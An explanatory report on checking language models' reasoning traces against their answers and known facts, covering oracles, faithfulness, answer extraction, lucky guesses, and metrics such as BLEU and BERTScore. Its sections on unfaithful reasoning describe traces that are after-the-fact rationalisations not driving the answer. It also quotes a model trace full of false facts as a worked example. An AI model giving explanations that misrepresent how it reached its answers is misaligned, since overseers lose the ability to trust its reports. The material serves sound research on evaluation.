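# Checking a language model's stated reasoning against its final answer and against known facts

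## What is being compared when a model's reasoning is checked?

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on the text before it. When asked a question, the model can give only an answer or also write out steps and reasons. Developers encourage the longer form because intermediate steps help models with hard problems in logic, mathematics and science. Readers can also inspect the steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for doing this, starts from the observation that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning.

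Checking a model's reasoning involves three pieces of text: the question, the reasoning trace and the final answer. The reasoning trace is any steps or explanation the model writes before or after its final answer. Models trained to reason at length usually write the trace first. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tests models on factual questions. Its prompts request the opposite order, with a verdict of yes, no or "I don't know" followed by a numbered list of the knowledge behind it.

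Checking an output means comparing one of these texts with something else. "Checking the reasoning" can refer to several such comparisons, and one output can pass some and fail others.

### Test oracles

Software engineers have worked on a general form of this problem since the 1970s. When a test runs a program on an input, someone or something must decide whether the result is acceptable. The procedure for deciding is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. It defines an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activities (inputs and observed responses) to true or false, which means the oracle may return no value for some sequences. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead.

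Barr and colleagues also define a ground-truth oracle G that always gives the right verdict, though nobody has one outside trivial cases. Oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts everything acceptable (G(a) ⇒ D(a)).

The tester decides what counts as acceptable and how much of the program's behaviour to examine. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden allowed test output to consist of final values or of "intermediate traces of selected variables". A language model's final answer corresponds to the final value, and its reasoning trace corresponds loosely to the intermediate traces. An oracle that examines only the answer may be sound for a tester who cares only about answers, but it is unsound for one who also wants true reasons, because it accepts right answers with false explanations.

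Oracles also differ in authority. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that two checks can have the same syntax even though one encodes a written specification and the other only a model's guess. Michael Bolton, the tester who writes DevelopSense, argues that every oracle is fallible and that no number of passed tests proves a program correct.

### One output, four comparisons

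Li and colleagues asked Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same conflict or war. The correct answer is yes, because both men served in both world wars. Karbyshev was a Russian and later Soviet military engineer, and Bernacchi was an Australian physicist and Antarctic explorer who served in the British naval reserve. The model answered yes and then gave six numbered reasons, most of them supposedly from a news outlet or website.

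| Point in the model's trace | Historical record |
|---|---|
| 1. Karbyshev fought in the Chechen wars and the invasion of Ukraine | He died in February 1945, decades before either |
| 2. Bernacchi served in the British Army in both world wars | Right wars, wrong service |
| 3. Dates of the two world wars | Correct |
| 4. Karbyshev's birth year is 1960, so he was alive in World War II | His birth year is 1880 |
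| 5. Bernacchi lived from 1876 to 1974 | He died in 1942 |
| 6. Both men were alive in both wars, so they potentially took part in the same one | They did share both wars, but being alive during a war is no evidence of service |

The simplest check sets the model's answer beside a reference answer. Both are yes, and the output passes.

Comparing the trace with reference facts, the statements that a tester takes as true, gives the opposite result. Only the dates of the wars are entirely correct. The trace is grossly wrong about when Karbyshev lived and where he fought, which are the facts that decide the question.

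A tester can also check reasoning-answer consistency, which is whether the final answer follows from the model's reasoning as written, true or not. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) counts an output as consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer, and explicitly excludes correctness. In the Karbyshev output, point 6 and the answer both lean towards yes. But the dates in the trace lead to no, because a man born in 1960 fought in neither world war, and Bernacchi died when Karbyshev was about fourteen, some twenty years before the first Chechen war. The output therefore passes if the checker looks only at the closing sentence, but fails if the checker works through the premises.

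Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the process that produced the answer, which the text does not show. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people; an explanation can have either without the other. In the Karbyshev output, the "yes" came first. Since the model generates tokens in order, the six points cannot have produced it, though they could still describe what the model relied on. Perhaps the training text had linked both names with the world wars, or perhaps the model tends to answer yes to questions like this; the output is consistent with either explanation.

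### What the text can settle

With a reference answer and reference facts, a reader can use a saved transcript to check whether the model's answer is correct, whether its stated facts are true, and whether its reasoning is consistent with its answer, all without access to the model. A transcript alone cannot establish faithfulness, because faithfulness is a causal property. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents it as the path P → C → A, in which the prompt P should influence the answer A through the chain of reasoning C. In the unfaithful case, a shortcut, P → A, bypasses C, though the reasoning may still look sensible and agree with the answer. To find out whether C was necessary, an experimenter has to alter C and see what happens to A.

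*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, in which an experimenter changes a step that ought to matter and sees whether the answer changes. For the Karbyshev question, the experimenter could have the model write its reasons first, shift the dates of the general's life and wars by eighty years, and let the model continue to an answer. If the answer is still yes, it probably did not depend much on the stated reasons.

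Even then, the experimenter has only an estimate of faithfulness. *SIFT* (2026) defines ground-truth faithfulness as 1 if the computation described in the trace causally produced the answer and 0 otherwise, and treats it as not directly observable. Researchers approximate it by expert audit, or by constructing cases in which a cue settles the answer but the trace omits it. Zaman and Srivastava, as relayed by Nwadike and colleagues, argue that many tests of this kind require a trace to mention every cue that influenced the answer, and so fail to distinguish an incomplete trace from one that played no causal part in the answer.

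A trace can therefore be consistent with its answer and still be an after-the-fact rationalisation, as Santano acknowledges. A trace can also report the model's reasoning faithfully and contain a false claim. If Llama2-7B had really relied on a 1960 birth date, a trace that included that date would have been faithful even though the date was wrong.

Some comparisons need only the text of the model's reasoning, but developers do not always release it. Santano received only summaries of the reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under the default settings. A consistency verdict based on a summary may not hold for the full reasoning.

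### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong reasoning

The answer and the reasoning can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Li and colleagues give an example of each. The example where both are right is a sample response they wrote into their prompt, and the other three are real model outputs.

| | Reasoning right | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Did a James Cameron film come out during Barack Obama's presidency? Yes: Obama held office from 2009 to 2017, and *Avatar* came out in 2009. | Did Karbyshev and Bernacchi take part in the same war? Yes, but with a 1960 birth date and service in Chechnya. |
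| **Answer wrong** | On a question about the 1874 Canadian federal election, Mistral-7B listed correct facts from which "yes" follows, and did not answer yes. | Were the North African wildfires the earliest of several disasters in 2023? GPT-3.5 answered yes, because they came first in the user's list. |

A correct answer with a flawed derivation, as in the Karbyshev case, is a lucky guess. In the wildfire case, the user supplied a list of disasters and their locations with almost no dates, and the model made a different kind of error by treating the order of the list as the order of events.

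The Canadian case is harder to place than the table suggests. It is listed under "reasoning right" because its facts are correct, but the error occurred between those facts and the answer. A tester who counts that last inference as part of the reasoning would move the case one cell to the right, leaving very little in its original cell. An oracle that compares only facts would pass the Canadian trace, just as an oracle that compares only answers passes the Karbyshev output. To catch the Canadian error from the trace, a tester has to check whether the stated facts and the answer are consistent.

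Papers in this literature use terms differently. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses a similar grid to sort outputs on synthetic problems, each with a known correct chain, and labels an output "faithful" when both its reasoning step and its solution match that chain. The paper calls this consistency-based faithfulness and notes that this definition cannot distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from post hoc explanation. To make that distinction, it adds a stricter definition, which requires intervening on the reasoning and observing how the solution changes. Outputs that are faithful in the stricter sense are also faithful in the looser one, but not vice versa.

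### Criteria for single steps

In the grid, a whole trace gets one verdict, but many evaluators work step by step. Lee and Hockenmaier group the qualities these evaluators look for into factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is factual if reliable sources support it. Groundedness is narrower and requires the step to be true according to the query and any material that comes with it. If a retrieved document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that gives 1789 is ungrounded. Point 4 of the Karbyshev trace, which gives the 1960 birth date, fails on factuality. Groundedness hardly applies to it because the question contained no dates.

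Validity means that a step contains no logical errors. Strict definitions require the earlier steps to entail it, while looser ones require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, a valid step is usually one with a correct calculation. Point 4 also fails on validity, for a separate reason. Someone born in 1960 could not have been alive during a war that, according to point 3, ended in 1945.

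A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains the 42. Point 6 of the Karbyshev trace has the same defect because it includes the claim that the general was alive in World War I, which appears in no earlier point. Lee and Hockenmaier regard coherence as more subjective than the other criteria. Two groups of annotators disagreed about whether a step stating the truism that a part of something is present in that thing was necessary.

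Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct final answer. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four given numbers, such as by calculating 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The first step is useful because it is part of a solution. A broader version estimates a step's value by sampling continuations from it and taking their average or maximum reward. This requires only the correct final answer and no human labels, so it is easy to apply at scale. However, a false step can score well if its continuations still reach the correct answer.

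These criteria are independent, and a step can fail several at once, as point 4 does. They only partly match the four comparisons, and none of them corresponds to faithfulness. Factuality is the comparison with reference facts, and validity is close to consistency when a tester applies it to the inference from the last step to the answer.

### Triples and graphs

To compare a trace with reference facts automatically, a program needs both in a common form. This is often a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object. Li and colleagues write Barack Obama's birthplace as place_of_birth(Barack Obama, Honolulu). Similarly, point 4 of the Karbyshev trace becomes (Karbyshev, year of birth, 1960), while the reference facts contain (Karbyshev, year of birth, 1880). These two triples differ only in the object, so the program can locate the error as well as detect it.

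A set of triples forms a graph in which each entity is a node and each relation is an edge between two nodes. This graph is the semantic structure of the text, and a semantic-structure oracle is a test oracle that compares the graph of a trace with the graph of the reference facts. In the reference graph for the Karbyshev question, "took part in" edges run from both Karbyshev and Bernacchi to World War I, so the answer is yes. In the graph of the model's trace, Karbyshev's edges run to the Chechen wars and the invasion of Ukraine, while Bernacchi's run to the two world wars, so the two men share no war.

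## What does scoring only the final answer miss?

Most published scores for language models describe only final answers. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers compare models on what they call reasoning benchmarks but usually report exact match or pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on one attempt. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference string, usually after light clean-up. The evaluation toolkit HELM uses a looser version, quasi-exact match, which ignores capitalization, punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so "The Thames." matches "thames".

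This kind of scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, and it accepts lucky guesses such as the Karbyshev answer.

### Finding the answer in the response

A response with written-out reasoning can run to thousands of words, and a program has to find the final answer in it before comparing that answer with the correct one. Most programs do this step, called answer extraction, with regular expressions, which are text search patterns.

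In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of pattern affects the score. They applied five extraction rules to the responses of five open reasoning models, counting a response as wrong if the rule found no answer. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with up to ten options) and GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems).

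| Method | How it finds the answer | MMLU-Pro (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | A set phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| flexible-extract | An option letter in brackets, or a number in GSM8K | 47.2 | 33.3 |
| instructed-format | A format that the prompt tells the model to use | 52.6 | 93.5 |
| last-extract | The last capital letter standing alone | 66.8 | not useful |
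| answer-is-correct | Many phrasings, such as "X should be the answer" | 68.4 | 89.6 |
| Answer regeneration | A second call to the model | 77.0 | 95.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scores 15.3% under one scoring rule and 68.4% under another. Scores from the instructed-format rule are less comparable with the rest because that rule changes the prompt and therefore the responses.

The choice of extraction rule also changed the ranking of models. On the original MMLU, which has four options per question, strict-match put the smallest of the three Qwen3 models first, while answer-is-correct put the middle one first. Only answer regeneration ranked them by size. In this method, the model receives the question and its own reasoning again, followed by "Answer:", and produces a short reply that a program can easily read. Jo and colleagues labelled 300 responses on which regeneration and the extraction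 rules disagreed, and regeneration matched their labels far more often than the rules did. Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% on MMLU when it regenerated its own answers and 86.3% when a model with 0.6 billion parameters did so. The second call therefore seems mostly to extract an existing answer rather than solve the question again, though it can still return an answer that differs from the one in the response.

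Scores also depend on what a scorer does when it cannot find an answer in a response. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a pipeline that found an answer in only 44% of one model's responses to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the other 56% wrong. According to *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), the scorers for two benchmarks with images, MMMU and ScienceQA, choose an option at random when they cannot read the response, so a model can get credit by chance. The scorer for PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, applied a matching step even to responses it had already read. For a Llama model, this step replaced a correctly read answer with a different option on 153 of 600 questions.

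### Deciding whether two answers are the same

Exact match treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. Rule-based equivalence checkers reduce this problem by converting both answers to mathematical expressions and testing whether they are equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical checker, which parses the model's answer with the open-source library Math-Verify, accepts it if the resulting string equals the reference, and otherwise runs the library's equivalence test.

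Some harmless differences still cause rejections. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a reference answer of (3, +∞) and a model answer of (3, ∞), which differ only in the plus sign. Language models are more flexible checkers, but they can be too generous. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such checkers, reports that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. An accepted answer is therefore almost certainly right, but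 a rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based answer checking had lower recall for stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly.

The reference answer can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. For this reason, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) divides apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors, and counts only model errors against the model.

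### How many correct answers are guesses?

Even a perfect answer checker accepts guesses that happen to be right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses the rest at random. Half of its guesses are right, which adds 20 percentage points, so its accuracy is 80%. A quarter of its correct answers (20 out of 80) are guesses.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the chance that a guess is right, and *K* the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. Then:

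- *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, because correct answers come from knowledge or from successful guesses
- *K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is the same equation solved for *K*
- the share of correct answers that are guesses is (1 − *K*)*c* / *a*

The share of correct answers that are guesses depends on the number of options. For a model with 80% accuracy, it is 25% with two options, about 8% with four and about 3% with ten. The share also rises as accuracy falls toward chance. Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the readable items correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Under the formula, knowledge accounts for correct answers on only 18.1% of the items, and 53.0% of the correct answers were guesses.

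These figures assume that the model either can answer a question without guessing or guesses uniformly among the options. A model that can rule out some options does better than chance when it guesses, so the formula overstates how many questions it can answer without guessing. Yes/no tests have a further problem if one answer is more common. Suppose 70% of the reference answers are "yes", and a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and outputs "yes" for the rest. It will score 88%, and nearly a third of its correct answers will be guesses.

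The calculation gives the expected proportion of lucky guesses but doesn't show which answers were guesses. It also leaves out cases where a model knows the answer but writes a false explanation for it, which may be what happened in the Karbyshev example. For open-ended questions, where *c* is close to zero, it predicts almost no lucky guesses. Someone has to read the derivations to find out how often they occur there.

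### PRIME

A wrong method can produce the right answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that uses the circumference formula, 2π*r*, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The result, 4π, is correct because the area formula, π*r*², gives the same value when *r* is 2. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts the solution. A rule-based checker in the same example rejected it, but only because the model had written "4pi" instead of "4π".

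PRIME is a benchmark that tests how well checkers judge both the answer and the derivation. Wang and colleagues started with more than 7 million problems in mathematics, science and engineering, mainly from university textbooks and final exams. They used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to remove questions without a single checkable answer. They then had three stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempt the problems, and kept only those for which at least one model reached the textbook answer. They also reduced the number of problems from over-represented subjects.

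Several reasoning models then each wrote one solution to every remaining problem. GPT-OSS-120B judged each solution eight times, and Wang and colleagues discarded every solution on which all eight verdicts agreed. Eighteen subject experts labelled the remaining solutions, about 2,530 in total. They marked whether each final answer was correct and gave a separate overall label, which is positive only if the derivation is also sound and leads to that answer.

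The experts found that 16.98% of the responses were lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues present this as the result of annotating responses to 2,500 prompts, but it probably describes the benchmark after filtering. The accuracies in their tables imply 2,527 samples, of which 429 (16.98%) are lucky guesses. This percentage is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers, so the rate among correct answers must be higher.

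The next table shows how often several checkers agreed with the experts about the answer (outcome accuracy) and about the whole solution (overall accuracy).

| Checker | Outcome accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, rule-based | 67.71 | 65.93 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to compare answers | 88.68 | 73.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.99 | 81.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode | 91.81 | 85.99 |
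| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 91.57 | 87.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 91.52 | 88.56 |

CompassVerifier-32B is nearly as good as the general models at judging answers, but its score falls 15 points when the derivation counts too. It flagged only 4.66% of the lucky guesses as flawed, as might be expected of a model built to compare answers. The general models were prompted to give separate verdicts on the process and the result. Math-Verify has a small gap between the two scores because it wrongly rejects many correct answers. Some of those come with flawed derivations, as in the "4pi" case, so rejecting them is right when the derivation counts.

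A hypothetical checker that judged every answer correctly but ignored every derivation would be wrong only on the 429 lucky guesses, giving it an overall accuracy of 83.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best checker by this measure, scores less than six points higher.

These accuracies don't describe performance on ordinary outputs. The benchmark contains only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent verdicts, so it leaves out the easy cases and any errors that the model consistently missed. Checkers would probably score higher on an unfiltered sample, and the rate of lucky guesses could differ substantially. GPT-OSS-120B itself caught 45.92% of the lucky guesses, but that result is hard to interpret because the cases were selected for the inconsistency of its own verdicts.

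### Rewarding sound derivations

Answer checkers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. If the checker grades only the final answer, training also rewards lucky guesses.

Wang and colleagues tested an alternative on two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version of each model received a reward whenever its final answer was correct, and the other only if its derivation was also sound. GPT-OSS-120B was the checker in both conditions, and training lasted 300 steps.

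| Test of Qwen3-14B | Answer-only reward (%) | Answer and derivation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.85 | 37.14 | +8.29 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.61 | 30.73 | +9.12 |
| Beyond-AIME | 11.27 | 18.58 | +7.31 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.17 | 50.66 | +5.49 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.26 | 31.60 | −9.66 |
| MATH-500 | 85.00 | 91.20 | +6.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.86 | 69.61 | +0.75 |

The stricter reward clearly helped on the first three tests, which are competition mathematics. But the 14B model lost almost ten points on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. The 8B model improved on all seven tests, including SuperGPQA, so the loss may not be a general effect of the method. Each condition has one reported score, with no measure of how much scores would vary if training were repeated.

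The experiment provides evidence that checking derivations during training can improve final answers. It does not show that the trained models reason more soundly, because all seven tests grade only answers. Experts could test this directly by reading correct solutions from both versions and counting the lucky guesses.

Wang and colleagues also trained the two base models with five model-based checkers. Checkers with higher overall accuracy on PRIME produced better models. *R*², the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 0.937 for the 8B model and 0.920 for the 14B model. With only five checkers, this evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

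### How often is the reasoning behind a correct answer flawed?

The best-known figure comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. Up to five experts annotated each one, and it stayed in the dataset only if three of them agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, possibly including many of the hardest. A missing justification counted as an error if it affected the solution's validity.

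In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on competition problems. Graduate students in mathematics judged whether every step followed from the problem and earlier steps. A solution failed if it found a pattern in a few examples and assumed the pattern held in general, even if that assumption was correct.

Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 traces from three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists annotated most of the traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. This study counted only false claims as errors, not omitted proofs.

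*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) provides weaker evidence, from three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Language models graded each step of a trace 0, 0.5 or 1, and Advani classed the trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8.

| Study | Problems | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K, grade-school maths | 3.5% |
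| Zheng and colleagues | MATH, competition maths | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Competition maths | 50.4% (59 of 117) |
| Advani | GSM8K | 44.3% to 62.7%, depending on the model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 15.6% (24 of 154) |

Within ProcessBench, the rate rises steeply with problem difficulty. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Zheng and Advani both used GSM8K and models of similar age, yet Zheng found flaws in 3.5% of correct solutions and Advani in about half. Most of that difference probably comes from the grading, and the expert labels are more reliable. The 51.8% figure is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. The lower rate for the 2026 models may reflect better reasoning, but those models were also tested on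 a different subject, with a different definition of an error.

Many of the flaws in the 2026 traces were minor. Of the 24 correct answers with a false step, eight had an error that the model later repaired or that belonged to an approach it was only exploring. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a slip in calculation or algebra that did not affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases, or 1.3% of the correct answers. One of these questions asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is attached to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity, and the frequency falls because of the added mass. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the two sets of annotations agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a trace contained any error.

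*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that, on one set of riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but correct reasoning only 89.3% of the time. At least 9.5% of its responses therefore combined a right answer with wrong reasoning, as did at least 4.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

A checker can score well overall while missing every trace that contains a false step but ends in a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a checker would find flawed traces if it only compared the final answer with a correct reference. It would flag all 83 traces with wrong answers, none of the 24 with a correct answer and a false step, and none of the 130 clean traces. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and clean traces, would be 0.888. When the eight language models in the study read the reasoning without a reference answer, the best of them, Claude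 Fable 5, reached 0.844.

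## Why do shared words and similar embeddings misjudge reasoning?

To score a reasoning trace automatically, a program needs something to compare it with. Some datasets supply a reference explanation for each question, and the easiest comparison measures how similar the trace is to it. Lexical overlap scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, count the words and word sequences shared by the two texts. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead, so different words with similar meanings can match.

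Researchers developed these metrics for other tasks: BLEU (2002) for machine translation, ROUGE (2004) for summaries, and BERTScore (2019) for generated text in general, with tests on translations and image captions. A translation that shares most of its words with a professional translation usually means much the same thing. But one wrong word in an explanation can make the whole argument false, and a correct explanation may share few words with the reference.

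### BLEU

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. BLEU measures how many of the *n*-grams in a candidate text also occur in the reference, usually for runs of one to four words. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each *n* from 1 to 4, count the candidate's *n*-grams that match one in the reference. Each *n*-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing.
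2. Divide each count by the number of *n*-grams of that length in the candidate. This gives four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. It is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

The full formula is BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

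Single-word matches are meant to reward the right content, and longer matches fluent word order. Without the brevity penalty, a candidate of just four consecutive words from the reference would get a perfect score. The standard version adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, because it is meant to score a translation system. It is less stable on a single sentence. If no run of four words matches, *p*₄ and the score are both zero, unless the program uses a smoothed variant.

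### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. Dividing the length of the LCS by the length of the candidate gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × LCS / (candidate length + reference length)

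Suppose the reference is "Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016", and the candidate inserts "never" before "won". The candidate is false, but its eleven words include all ten words of the reference in order, so the score is 20/21, or about 0.95.

"The 2016 literature Nobel went to Dylan" is a true seven-word paraphrase. Five of its words occur in the reference if capitalization is ignored, but in a different order. The longest common subsequence is only two words long, such as "the" and "2016", which gives a score of 4/17, or about 0.24.

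The table adds three sentences that each replace one word of the reference. The BLEU scores use the formula above without smoothing.

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2015 | No | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Bob Marley won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 | No | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Bob Dylan never won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 | No | 0.95 | 0.74 |
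| Bob Dylan received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The 2016 literature Nobel went to Dylan | Yes | 0.24 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-L gives the same score to a wrong year, a wrong person and a harmless synonym, because each changes one word in ten. BLEU scores both true sentences lower than all three false ones. It penalises "received" more than "2015" only because "received" is in the middle of the sentence, where a change breaks more *n*-grams than at the end.

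### Order and missing steps

Explanations also depend on how their statements are connected. For the violin mute in the physics questions above, the reference might be "The frequency falls because the mute adds mass". The candidate "The mute adds mass because the frequency falls" uses exactly the same words but reverses cause and effect. Its BLEU score is 0.54, or 0.93 if BLEU counts only single words and two-word runs. The penalty shrinks as the two clauses get longer, because swapping them breaks only the *n*-grams around "because".

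ROUGE-L is more sensitive to order, but it also penalises harmless reordering. If a trace has two independent steps of equal length, and the model writes them in the opposite order from the reference, the score over the whole text can fall to about 0.5. A trace that puts a conclusion before its premise could lose just as much.

Leaving out a step lowers the ROUGE-L score only slightly. Suppose a reference has ten steps of ten words each, and a trace reproduces nine of them exactly. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.9 and its ROUGE-L score is about 0.95. The score is the same whether the missing step was a remark or the one inference that the proof depends on.

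### BERTScore

Word matching fails on simple synonyms. In the slides for their conference talk on *BERTScore*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the reference "The weather is cold today". BLEU gives a higher score to a candidate that calls the weather sunny than to "It is freezing today". ROUGE-L also ranks the sunny candidate higher, at 0.80 against 0.44. An earlier metric, METEOR, added word stems, a synonym dictionary and a table of paraphrases, but these resources exist in full for only a few languages.

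*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced the dictionary with contextual embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token. A contextual embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has different embeddings in sentences about rivers and money. The embeddings come from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which learned them largely by predicting hidden words in ordinary text.

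The program computes the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the candidate. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. Each token is then paired with its most similar token in the other text. Writing *x* for the reference and *y* for the candidate:

- recall *R* = the average, over all tokens in *x*, of the highest similarity to any token in *y*
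- precision *P* = the average, over all tokens in *y*, of the highest similarity to any token in *x*
- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

"Cold" in the reference now closely matches "freezing" in the candidate, but the score is still an average over tokens. Suppose every word in the Dylan sentence is one token, the ten shared words match with a similarity of 0.98, and the best match for "never" has a similarity of only 0.70. Recall is then 0.98, precision is about 0.95 and F1 is about 0.97. A single word affects the score even less in a longer trace. In the Karbyshev trace, the birth year that invalidates the argument is one number in a list of six points.

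The pairing also doesn't test whether two words play the same role in their sentences. The formula matches each token separately to the most similar one in the other text, without checking who did what to whom. The embeddings carry some information about these roles, but words that fit into the same contexts tend to get similar embeddings even when they are opposites, such as "increase" and "decrease", or different values, such as two different years.

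Zhang and colleagues also tried giving rarer words more weight, which helped in some tests and not in others. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. This weighting could make judgments of reasoning worse, because "not" is a common word and would count for less than in the plain average.

### How much do embeddings help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but describe opposite journeys. For comparison, they used ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, some duplicates and some only related.

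The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERT trained on both kinds of pair | not reported | 0.831 |

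On the word-swapped pairs, BLEU and ROUGE-L are barely better than guessing. BERTScore does better, so contextual embeddings capture some differences in word order, but it still scores a pair with different meanings above a true paraphrase in nearly a third of comparisons. A BERT classifier trained on examples of both kinds reached 0.831, which suggests that BERTScore's pairing and averaging lose some of the information about meaning in the embeddings.

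Medical reports are a test closer to a reasoning trace, because they contain a series of findings that lead to a diagnosis. *AgentsEval* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 100 chest CT reports in two ways. The paraphrases kept every finding but changed the wording by increasing amounts. The altered versions changed the findings, from slightly changing a term to reversing about 90% of the statements. The table gives scores out of 100 for the findings section.

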